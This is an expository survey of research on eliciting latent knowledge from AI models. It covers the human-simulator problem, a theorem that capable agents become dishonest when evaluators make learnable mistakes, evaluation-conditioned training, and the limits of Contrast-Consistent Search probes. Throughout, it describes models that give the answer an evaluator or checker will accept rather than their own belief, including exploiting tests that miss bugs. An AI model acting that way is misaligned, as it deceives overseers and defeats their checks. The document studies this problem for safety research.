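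The most ambitious proposal is meant to close this gap by letting people use gradient descent themselves. It relies on a speculative technique called imitative generalization, which searches for the change to the human model of the world that would lead a person to make the best forecasts. The search uses learned predictions of the forecasts a person would make after adopting each change, and it penalizes changes that people find implausible. The operator then adopts the winning model and uses it to label the footage. If the search works, this is the best model that anyone could find with the available computation, and the labels can expose a reporter limited to what science would have discovered.

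But the best model for forecasting the footage may not represent the diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, meaning that the AI divides up the world differently from people. For example, an AI might forecast events from large-scale social patterns without ever representing what any individual wants. They worry most about mismatches that are harder to describe. If the best model has no variable for "diamond" or "robber", the operator can use it to forecast what the camera will show, but not to tell whether the diamond is in the room. It would be worse if the model had a variable called "diamond" but used it for something else, because the operator might not notice.

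Christiano and colleagues don't think this makes the task hopeless. They compare it to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe and a way to watch it run. Discovering the code might have taken tens of thousands of years, but people who already had it might work out within a few years which parts correspond to people and tables, because the right correspondence would be obvious once they found it. However, nobody has described how to recognize the right correspondence for an arbitrary model. The operator would therefore have to work out how to answer ordinary questions from an unfamiliar model of the world, which is what the reporter was supposed to do.

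Each improvement in the labels thus leaves a rival that simulates a better source of labels. For language models, the corresponding steps might be to replace crowd workers with experts and then give the experts AI tools. These steps are worth taking because they reduce the number of statements on which a bad readout would mislead its users. But they also reduce d, the fraction of statements on which the direct reporter and its strongest remaining rival disagree. By the bound above, accuracy is then even weaker evidence about which of the two a researcher has.

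Harris and colleagues try to use a simulated source. During training, they attach a description of the evaluator, including its faults, to each example. Once the model is in use, they describe an ideal evaluator instead and hope the model will answer accordingly. In one experiment, they gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The reward for wrongly approving an answer ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, compared with 1 for correctly rejecting it, and the description stated how suggestible the evaluator was. They then tested the model with a description that had not appeared in training, in which the evaluator was not suggestible at all.

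The model approved 21.6% of incorrect answers on average, compared with 47.9% after training without descriptions. The method worked well in six of the nine training runs but failed in the other three. In another experiment, on political even-handedness, models trained on slanted articles with accurate descriptions scored 64.8%, compared with 49.8% without descriptions. The original model, which was not trained on the slanted articles, scored 82.0%.

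These results suggest that a model can sometimes answer like a better judge than any it saw in training. They do not show whether the model is reporting its own belief or predicting what the better judge would say, because both give the same answer on one-digit sums. On a question that no judge understands, the model might use all its knowledge to predict an ideal judge's opinion, or it might predict a very good human expert's opinion and repeat the expert's mistake.

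### What the 2026 impossibility theorem proves

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the argument about ties and errors as two theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which are like the Bayes nets above but with added nodes for an agent's decisions and its reward, called utility. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent sees that variable when it decides. Such variables are observable to the agent, and all others are latent.

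In the main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The reports leave out sunshine, but it affects all three measurements, so the AI may be able to infer it. The developers see only the same reports and cannot compare an answer about sunshine with the actual sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. People and an AI can also differ in what they can infer from the same data. For example, if a drone streams its laser scans to its operator, the operator technically observes every point, but only the AI may be able to work out the objects' shapes.

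A training strategy consists of a reward that depends only on what the developers observe, a way of collecting data, and an algorithm that outputs a trained agent. An agent is robustly capable on a set of situations if it earns the highest expected reward in each of them. Friedl and colleagues then distinguish truth from honesty. An answer is truthful if it matches the actual value of the variable in question. It is honest if it is the most probable value according to the agent's own model of the world. In symbols, let Y be the variable, x what the agent observes, and Pr_A the agent's probabilities. The answer y is honest if, for every other possible value y′:

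Pr_A(Y = y | x) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | x)

A soccer referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will occasionally make a wrong call in good faith, which is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for an agent that is capable enough and whose observations settle the answer. Rewarding such an agent for the truth therefore also rewards it for honesty. But the evaluator, whether a person or an automated system, can reward only what it believes to be true. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an evaluation simulator, or a human simulator when the evaluator is human.

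By one theorem, every robustly capable agent is dishonest if its evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. The agent is dishonest because the answer the evaluator will accept earns the highest reward. The labels that repeated the human mistakes on 20 statements are a specific case of this problem. If the evaluator's mistakes are unpredictable, an agent may still do best by being honest.

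The theorem behind the paper's title covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. All the labels are right, but the engineer would miss some subtle bugs that do not appear in the training data. The proof compares two goals, saying what is true and saying what the engineer believes:

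1. On the training data, the engineer is always right, so the same answers are best for both goals.
2. An agent that pursues the engineer's approval everywhere therefore earns the highest possible reward in training.
3. On code with the subtle bugs, the two goals require different answers, and this agent gives the engineer's wrong one.
4. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that earn the highest reward in training, it may output this agent instead of an honest one.

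Indifference here means that, for all the developers know, the algorithm may output either agent. This assumption already contains much of the conclusion. The proof adds that perfect feedback in training does not eliminate the evaluation simulator from the candidates. The proof does not show how likely training is to select the simulator. The abstract contains the stronger claim that no strategy based only on feedback about behavior can be certain to produce an honest agent. That follows only if every such strategy is indifferent. If someone could show that gradient descent reliably finds the honest agent when both agents fit the data, the theorem would not apply.

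Some of the other assumptions make the result stronger, because they make the developers' task easier and still don't rule out the evaluation simulator. The agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so there is no ontology mismatch, and the questions are unambiguous. The evaluator also has a correct model of the world and errs only because some things are hidden from them.

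The theorem on learnable mistakes has narrower conditions. It covers almost all single-decision settings where the best answer depends on the circumstances and the answer affects only the reward. Chatbot conversations often violate this last condition because people act on what the chatbot tells them.

The impossibility theorem also allows for better instruments, which could let evaluators observe facts they can now only infer. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle observed it directly through a telescope. If evaluators could observe the answer to every question anyone might ask, they would never be wrong, and the theorem would not apply. Friedl and colleagues think this will probably never happen for all the facts of interest.

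They suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internals, to provide feedback beyond what people can judge from its answers. A probe reads a model's internals, but the argument can still apply to it. If researchers fit the probe to human labels and select it for accuracy, they are still judging only whether its verdicts match the labels, and a direction that tracks expert opinion can match them as well as one that tracks the model's belief. Researchers would need some further reason to expect the probe to find the model's belief, such as how the model stores it or how simple it is to read.

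## Why training on text makes the ambiguity harder

Training on text rewards a model for representing writers' beliefs, because those beliefs shape what they write. A statement's truth affects the loss only if it affects the text. A probe on a language model can therefore find a representation of human opinion that the model has already built, whereas the SmartVault's reporter would have had to build one itself.

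### What text prediction rewards

According to *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022), a writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and expresses it in words. The model is trained only on the words, but the opening of a document is evidence about the writer's beliefs, and those beliefs help predict the rest. If a document begins by listing evidence that rutabagas are sentient, the model has to predict what else such a writer would believe in order to continue it plausibly, even though hardly anyone believes the claim and it is presumably false.

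Andreas gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the continuation had Pat predict that both would fall at the same rate. When it said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the continuation had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then explained that this was wrong because a vacuum chamber has no air resistance. GPT-3 could evidently produce both the layperson's mistake and the correct physics. But the correct physics also appears in textbooks, so we can't tell from the story whether the model relied on a belief of its own or on expert opinion.

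To study this in a controlled setting, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three equally common kinds of author. A-authors believe one set of propositions, B-authors believe another, and O-authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article is a list of ten propositions that its author believes. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles without author labels. A linear probe on the network's activations halfway through an article identified the kind of author 98% of the time. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A-articles, it generated A-type propositions 89% of the time.

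The training data would have looked the same whichever authors were right, so the network could learn what each kind of author believed but not what was true. Andreas concludes that the network as a whole has no coherent belief about its toy world. He extends this to real models trained on writers who disagree, concluding, much as Shanahan and colleagues do, that we should not expect the model as a whole to have a belief about any proposition. But real text, unlike the toy encyclopedia, carries information about truth as well as opinion, because real writers live in the same world and what they observe affects what they write.

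A language model has to estimate people's opinions anyway, so a human simulator built on it needs much less additional computation than one built on the SmartVault's predictor. Christiano and colleagues note that perfect inference in the human's Bayes net would take an infeasible amount of computation, so the SmartVault's simulator would have to approximate it as well as it could. If a language model has already done the inference, a probe doesn't have to repeat it.

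### A prediction as a sum over speakers

If a model does not know who is speaking, it has to consider several possible speakers and weight what each would say by how likely that speaker is:

P(text | context) = Σ P(speaker | context) × P(text | speaker, context)

The sum runs over all the possible speakers. Suppose someone asks whether people use only 10% of their brains, and the context leaves open whether a layperson or an expert will answer. The model gives the layperson a weight of 0.7 and expects a layperson to affirm the myth with probability 0.9. It gives the expert a weight of 0.3 and expects an expert to affirm it with probability 0.05. The model's probability for "yes" is then:

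0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645

Now suppose the same speaker has already answered a similar question correctly, perhaps about whether lightning can strike the same place twice. Assume that a layperson answers each such question correctly with probability 0.1 and an expert with probability 0.95, and that a given speaker's answers are independent of each other. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the corresponding probability, which gives 0.07 for the layperson and 0.285 for the expert, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

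| Earlier correct answers | Weight of layperson | Weight of expert | Probability of affirming the myth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.645 |
| One | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Two | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

The output has fallen from 64.5% to 7%, but the model's beliefs about brains need not have changed. It still predicts that laypeople and experts would each answer as before, and facts about lightning are no evidence about neurons. Only its estimate of who is speaking has changed, so we shouldn't treat either number as the model's own confidence in the myth. A model that was certain the myth was false could produce both numbers, and so could a model that had no view.

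Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, found a shift of this kind in Meta's Llama 3 8B. They had the model complete sentences about which language someone speaks, each preceded by either true or false sentences of the same type. The model gave the correct answer a probability about 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. False sentences about other people suggest that the writer is unreliable, even though they are no evidence about which language this person speaks.

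The same output can also come from different internal states. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) explains this for a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits tokens with probabilities that depend on the state. The best possible predictor computes the probability of each hidden state and uses these to compute the probabilities of the next token. Its beliefs about the hidden state can't always be recovered from the token probabilities, because different beliefs can produce the same ones. In the brain example, a model that represented only one kind of speaker, who affirms such myths 64.5% of the time, would initially give the same answer as the model with two kinds of speaker. After one correct answer, it would still give 64.5%, while the model with two kinds of speaker would give 22%.

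This is a good reason to look at activations as well as outputs, but it does not guarantee that the activations contain the model's own verdict on the myth. To see when they would have to, we can expand the last term of the sum over the ways the world might be:

P(text | speaker, context) = Σ P(world | speaker, context) × P(text | speaker, world, context)

The state of the world matters for predicting text only if it changes what the writer would say. If brain scans had shown that 90% of the brain was idle, experts would have written something different, so the truth affects their text, but only through their opinions. In the example of the two medicines, the guideline would call the combination "safe" whether or not it causes bleeding, so a model needs to represent only medical opinion to predict guidelines. Nurses recording patients' symptoms would write something different if the combination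 were harmful, so representing the harm helps a model predict patient records.

### Whether prediction requires truth

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), by Levinstein and Herrmann, who later proposed the four requirements for belief, considers how far a system needs to track the truth in order to predict text. It responds to Bender and colleagues, who called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together by their probabilities without any reference to meaning. Levinstein and Herrmann reply, as they do to Shanahan, that a model may track the truth because doing so helps it predict. Similarly, an investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about how companies will perform.

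Levinstein and Herrmann do not claim that training must give a language model beliefs. Research on evolution describes situations where accurate beliefs bring little benefit, and even some where creatures do better by misperceiving what they stand to gain or lose. In others, a fixed response works as well as learning about the environment, or better. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

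The sum over speakers suggests that the answer could vary by subject. Representing common opinion predicts the text as well as representing the truth when nearly every writer is right, and better when most writers share a mistake. Representing the truth has an advantage when people record things they did not expect or do not understand, such as measurements, accidents and experimental results.

Levinstein and Herrmann suggest studying which latent variables a model uses, meaning unobserved quantities that help to predict observed ones. To predict a series of coin tosses, for example, you might estimate the coin's bias. In the formulas above, the speaker and the state of the world are both latent variables, and it is hard to tell from a model's accuracy which one it relies on. Levinstein and Herrmann also propose an experiment that puts more pressure on the model to track the truth, for example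 by asking it to think hard about a sentence before researchers probe its activations. They hope this would make a representation of truth easier to find, but acknowledge that it would not remove the conceptual problems with probes.

Ravfogel and colleagues built a small model in which they could watch a truth-like feature develop. A truth-like feature is an internal quantity that behaves like truth on ordinary statements, whether or not it is truth. Their training examples consisted of two statements, each with a subject and an attribute, such as "capital of France" and "Paris". With probability ρ, both attributes were correct. Otherwise, both were random. If the first statement was false, the second would be false too, so a model could predict the second attribute better by checking the first. When there are very many possible attributes, the benefit from knowing whether the example is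 a true one is:

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

The benefit is one bit per example when half the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. The smaller benefit was still enough to change how the model treated false examples. With ρ at 99%, the model memorized the correct attributes within 1,000 batches of training and predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even when the first was false. After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly distinguish true examples from false ones. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct second attribute when the first was false.

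This mechanism requires falsehoods to cluster in real text. In news articles whose events annotators had labeled, Ravfogel and colleagues found that 2.09% of the events certainly did not happen. Two events from the same article were both of this kind 0.09% of the time, compared with the 0.044% expected if such events were spread at random. This is only indirect evidence, because an article can correctly report that something did not happen.

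These results explain how a model could come to represent something like truth without any label for it, but they are not evidence that it represents truth rather than common opinion. In the small model, the "correct" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject in the training data. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly describe the truth that probes find in real models as consistency with most of the training examples. A feature of this kind would mark the myth about brains as true if most of the training text on the subject affirmed it. The feature could still help the model predict whether a writer who repeats one myth will repeat another.

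Even perfect next-token prediction does not guarantee that a model represents everything it could infer. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) defines a belief state as a summary of the past that contains everything needed to predict the future. It proves that, for some sequences, a model can get every next-token probability right even though the representation from which it computes those probabilities contains no belief state. The theorem does not show that training usually produces such a model, but it means that good predictions alone cannot prove that a probe on that representation will find the model's complete picture of the world.

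### Burns's case that a strong predictor will represent truth

Collin Burns, the first author of *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, guessed in 2022 that the models of the time represented roughly what a human would say is true, and nothing beyond that. He expected much stronger models to represent whether a statement is actually true as well, including when no human knows. He made two claims to support this:

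- If you showed such a model a series of very hard questions with correct answers, it would go on to answer similar questions correctly. This assumes that the model knows the answers, even though humans do not.
- If so, the model would learn to represent whether an input is true. Truthfulness is something it can infer about a speaker and use to predict what the speaker will say next, just as it can use the sentiment of a review to predict the rest of the review.

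The sum over speakers shows how this could work. Suppose a human expert could only guess the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions. The model starts by assigning a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a speaker who is right 95% of the time, and the rest to the expert. Each correct answer multiplies the odds in favor of the better speaker by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, so after 11 correct answers in a row, the model should assign that speaker a higher probability than the expert. Starting from 1 in a million, it would need 22. The model can recognize a run of correct answers only by comparing them with its own information, which supports Burns's claim that it would need to represent whether the answers are true.

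This argument depends on the model giving some probability to a speaker who knows more than any human. Burns suggested making it do so through prompting or changes to its training. He estimated about a 75–80% chance that a superhuman model would represent truth in the way he described, but most of that probability came from cases where a modification like this would be necessary. Ordinary text may help somewhat, because it contains few superhuman writers but many who know how things turned out, such as scientists reporting an experiment that has already happened. To predict their reports, a model has to predict the result, and the opinions people held beforehand may be a poor guide to it.

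One of Burns's two serious worries about his own argument was that a model might have superhuman knowledge without connecting it to language. He compared this to MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games better than any human but cannot put its concepts into words. A language model with this problem might never work out whether an English sentence is true, because doing so would not help it predict enough of the text. In the medicines example, it might use the pattern of bleeding when it predicts patient records, but not when it reads the sentence "These two common medicines are safe together".

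His other worry was that a superhuman model trained on human text would presumably still represent what a human would say, so a probe might find that instead of the model's belief. Burns thought researchers could identify the belief by properties that other truth-like features lack. Paul Christiano replied that the crucial question was how simple the truth would be to read out. The two worries reinforce each other. Knowing human opinion helps a model predict almost any text in which people make claims, whereas superhuman knowledge about a claim helps only in some contexts. If a model represents the truth of a sentence only in those contexts, that representation may never appear in the ordinary statements used to train a probe.

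### What reinforcement on checkable outcomes changes

Burns's argument was mainly about models that predict text. Developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and training makes the ones with higher rewards more probable. In one common form, the reward comes from a second model that predicts which responses people prefer, so human opinion also shapes this stage of training. In the other, a program checks the answer. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) calls this the de facto method for subjects where such checks are possible, such as mathematics and code. If y is the model's answer and y* is the correct one, the reward is:

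r(y) = 1 if y = y*, and 0 otherwise

The model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers, but this reward depends only on the answer.

Such a reward can penalize even the reliable-source simulator. If every expert would expect a program to work but it crashes when run, a model that predicts the experts' opinion gets no reward. The result of running the code doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it, so this method provides correctly labeled disagreement cases, which are scarce when people write the labels. Similarly, if developers rewarded a model for correctly predicting what happens to patients who take the two medicines, using its information about the harm would help it earn the reward, whatever the guideline says.

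But a model can also earn more reward by imitating better speakers. Suppose developers sample many answers to the question about brains and train the model on only the correct ones. In the example above, 80% of the correct answers would come from the model's expert and 20% from its layperson. Training on them would make the model answer as the expert more often, just as seeing one earlier correct answer did, without teaching it anything about brains. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning succeeds only if the original model already gives the desired behavior enough probability. An answer that none of the model's speakers would give is unlikely to be sampled, so training will rarely reward it. Longer reasoning may partly get around this, because a model can combine familiar steps into an answer that nobody has written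 down.

The checker may also make mistakes. TruthRL, a method that trains models to answer correctly or admit that they do not know, normally uses a language model to judge the answers. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that when a simple rule-based checker replaced this judge, the trained model declined to answer the vast majority of questions. Its truthfulness score was −3.6, compared with 37.2 under the usual judge. It made fewer false claims (3.6 versus 19.4), but only because it answered so few questions. Both checkers were supposed to reward the truth, yet they produced very different models. "What the checker will accept" is therefore another truth-like feature that is useful for a model to represent. If a set of software tests consistently misses one kind of bug, the model earns the most reward by predicting what the tests will accept, as the theorem on learnable mistakes by Friedl and colleagues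 implies.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used a probe that was fixed before reinforcement learning began. After training, some models gave the same verdict on everything, but the probe still found evidence in their activations of which answers were true. However, Nabi (2026), whose work *Honesty Is a Race* cites, found that a common reinforcement learning algorithm can rotate the direction in which this information lies. A newly trained probe was as accurate as before, but an old one might no longer align with that direction.

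These experiments show that information correlated with truth can survive reinforcement learning, but they don't show whose view that information represents. A probe that tracked a reliable source's opinion before this training could still track it afterwards. Reinforcement on outcomes makes it more plausible that a model knows things about mathematics and code that its human sources don't. It gives much less reason to expect that a probe trained on statements about cities and translations will detect this knowledge, or that the model has similar knowledge of subjects where answers can't be checked during training.

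### Asking a model to answer for a better evaluator

Developers can try Evaluation-Conditioned Training where no reliable checker exists. In this method, described earlier, Harris and colleagues tell a model about its evaluator's faults and later ask it to answer for a better evaluator. To test political even-handedness, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write responses in the styles of four editors, two progressive and two conservative, with one of each pair holding strong views and the other moderate ones. Progressive editors got strong responses to requests with a progressive stance and weak responses to requests with a conservative stance, and conservative editors got the reverse. Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these responses with a description of the right editor, a randomly chosen description, or no description. They then described an unbiased evaluator, which had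 not appeared in training, and tested the model on 1,350 new pairs of opposing requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the model had treated both sides alike. Harris and colleagues consider the results only indicative, because the judge is closely related to the model that wrote the training data.

The arithmetic experiment had the same three training conditions. A model checked users' one-digit sums, about half of which were wrong.

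| Model | Even-handedness | Wrong approvals in arithmetic | Accuracy in arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without descriptions | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with random descriptions | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with accurate descriptions | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Random descriptions did not help in either experiment, so the improvement came from matching the descriptions to the feedback rather than from adding text to the prompt. But the two experiments differed greatly when compared with the untuned models. In politics, training on slanted articles did a lot of damage, and accurate descriptions undid just under half of it, so a developer with the choice would have done better not to train the model. Harris and colleagues reply that the untuned model never saw the slanted data, so a comparison with it cannot show whether their method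 helps a model recover from that data.

In arithmetic, the untuned model's wrong approvals and accuracy add up to 100%, which suggests that the wrong approvals are a share of all problems, including those where the user was right. If so, the model already approved nearly every wrong answer before training. Training without descriptions did not fix this because the model had no information about which evaluator it faced, and approving a wrong answer earned the same average reward as rejecting it.

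When the descriptions were accurate, the best policy was to reject wrong answers if the evaluator was in the less suggestible half of the range and to approve everything otherwise. So half of the training examples already rewarded careful checking. The test evaluator was stricter than any in training, but the model could handle this by extending a pattern it could learn in training, without working out what a judge wiser than any it had encountered would think.

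Neither the one-digit sums nor the political experiment can show whether the model reported its own belief or predicted the evaluator's verdict. A model can be fair to two political sides by treating them alike without believing either. Describing a strict evaluator affects the sum over speakers in much the same way as showing the model earlier correct answers. The description changes whose standards the answer should meet, but it can leave what the model knows about the question unchanged.

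Harris and colleagues say they aim to elicit the model's latent knowledge of an "ideal" evaluator. This knowledge matches the model's own belief only if the model takes the ideal evaluator to be right about everything and uses all its own information to work out what that evaluator would say. They also discuss whether a model might take the description to refer only to evaluators that really exist, and ignore descriptions of ones that do not. They expect models to take even hypothetical evaluators seriously to some extent, but are uncertain about this.

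Suppose a developer asks about the two medicines and describes a medical panel that never makes mistakes. A model that takes the description literally would say the combination is harmful, whereas one that takes it to mean the best real panel would repeat the guideline. Either model could have produced the results in the table.

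## Whether logical consistency can pick out the model's own belief

Describing a better evaluator still ties the model's answers to somebody's judgment. Burns and colleagues tried to avoid relying on human judgment. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), trains a truth probe without labels, using only the rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. They expected few features of a language model besides truth to follow this rule.

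### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

CCS has four steps:

1. Turn each yes-no question into two texts, one for each answer. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text is true and the other false, and nobody has to say which.
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations over the last token.
3. Normalize the activations. The most obvious difference within a pair is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and a probe could simply learn to detect this. To prevent it, subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" texts.
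4. Train a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Gradient descent adjusts the probe's weights to lower this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term measures consistency. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would accept a probe that always outputs 0.5, so the other term rewards confidence by penalizing the probe unless at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. After training, the probe's answer to a question combines both texts:

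p(yes) = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

Suppose a probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "Are cats mammals? No" a probability of 0.2. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. The combined probability of "yes" is 0.85.

Now take the question "Do people use only 10% of their brains?" and suppose that the model knows this is a myth but most people believe it. Four possible probes would have these losses:

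| What the probe does | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the model's belief | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Tracks common opinion | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Is always undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Accepts both answers | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.9025 | 1.7125 |

The loss rules out a probe that is undecided about every statement and one that accepts every statement. But it is exactly the same for a probe that tracks the model's belief and one that tracks common opinion. People who believe a myth also reject its denial, so their opinion is as consistent as the truth. What a reliable source would say is equally consistent.

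The loss also leaves open which end of the probe's scale means "true", because a perfectly consistent probe has the same loss if you reverse all its verdicts. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, which relies on the test labels. They also described a way to identify the "true" end without labels. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, exactly one of them is true, so the claim that both are true must be false. The group that contains this combined claim is therefore the false group. This test can identify the "true" end without showing whose opinion the probe tracks, because common opinion would also pass it as long as people reject a combined claim when they reject part of it.

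### What the 2022 results showed

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models, including T5 and GPT-J, and ten datasets that covered film reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and common sense. They left one model out of the averages because its training data included nine of the datasets. Across the other five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels.

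They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd answers to other questions, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when they asked it directly, while the accuracy of the CCS probe rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe was evidently not just predicting the model's output. But starting the prompt with correct answers had much the same effect on the models, so the absurd answers may have confused UnifiedQA rather than led it to imitate someone who gives false answers.

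These results could not show whether the probe had found what the model believes or what a human would believe. The test questions had answers that people knew, so they included few cases where the two would differ. Burns said at the time that the work did not show that anyone could distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say.

### Why the loss fits any set of answers

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the tie between belief and opinion extends to every possible way of answering the questions. Let h be any rule that assigns each question a 1 for "yes" or a 0 for "no". It could be what most people think, or the result of a coin toss. Consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss is:

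[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

The consistency term cancels to zero, and the confidence term is zero because either h or 1 − h is always zero. No probe can have a lower loss, so the loss cannot favor the truth over any other set of answers.

Another theorem covers real probes, which output values between 0 and 1. It shows that any such probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers without changing its loss. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen one, the change replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. In the example about cats, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, so the answer changes to "no".

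This theorem requires a small correction to the loss. The original confidence term rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1, so flipping the answer about cats would lower the loss from 0.05 to 0.02. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the term with min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)², which makes the loss 0.02 for both answers.

The theorems concern only the loss, so they do not show that a linear probe can express every rule or that training would find it. A model's activations contain no information about coin tosses, so no probe could predict them for new questions. But representing what people and experts think helps a model predict text, so a probe may well find those opinions. The theorems are therefore a greater problem for distinguishing the model's beliefs from human opinions than the coin-toss example suggests. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that if CCS does find knowledge, the reason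 must be something about the model, the prompt or the training procedure, and that nobody has given a good argument why any of these should favor knowledge.

### How CCS found a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice by adding distractions to the text. They mainly used the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and trained 50 probes per experiment from different random starting points. They also tried two standard methods that don't use consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, and k-means sorts those differences into two clusters.

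In one experiment on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to the end of the rest. With these words added, CCS, PCA and k-means did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the pairs by the added word instead, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy.

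Such a probe can have a low loss by detecting a combination of words. Its output is high for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and low otherwise. The theorem describes this probe, with the added word as the rule h. Detecting "Banana" alone would not be enough, because both texts in a pair end with the same word and would get the same probability.

In a more realistic version, Farquhar and colleagues wrote a prompt that described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. They gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review and ended the prompt with "What do you think?" CCS, PCA and k-means all predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A probe trained on correct labels still worked well, so the activations contained the right answer but the unsupervised methods did not find it.

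These probes may have tracked something other than Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the answer. The prompt also made agreement with Alice the most likely continuation, so the probes may have tracked likelihood.

Another experiment rules out simple word matching, because Alice never states her opinion on the text being classified. The task was to choose the topic of a short text. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, which she refused to say because she opposed capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies, while CCS did relatively well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer on both. But Alice's answers misled the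 CCS probes only on Chinchilla. Probes on a version of T5 trained to follow instructions remained accurate on companies, and in the film review experiment, they were misled only after several repetitions of Alice's opinion.

These experiments show that CCS can find a speaker's opinion, but they don't show that it usually does. They also suggest that the consistency rule contributed little to CCS's success. CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, even though PCA ignores consistency. In Burns and colleagues' results, PCA averaged 70.1% accuracy, only 1.1 points below CCS.

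Fabien Roger (2023) found further evidence of this in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. A probe that always answers 0.4 has a loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2, but CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than this on questions outside their training set. They often rated both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false, and were still counted as right because they gave the correct answer the higher score. Even probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because Roger, like Burns and colleagues, used the test labels to choose each probe's sign.

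### Whether the truth-like features can be listed

In 2022, Burns proposed a way to handle the possibility that a probe finds human opinion instead of the model's belief. He guessed that a model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. For an ordinary question, it may be useful for the model to represent whether the answer is true and whether a human would think so, but rarely what Bill Gates in particular would think. Researchers could search for one feature with a low CCS loss, then for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on until they had found them all. They would then need only a little more information to tell which feature is the model's belief.

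Singling out one of k candidates takes log₂ k bits, or that many yes-no answers. Burns imagined needing one to three bits, enough for two to eight candidates. He thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not make the problem very different.

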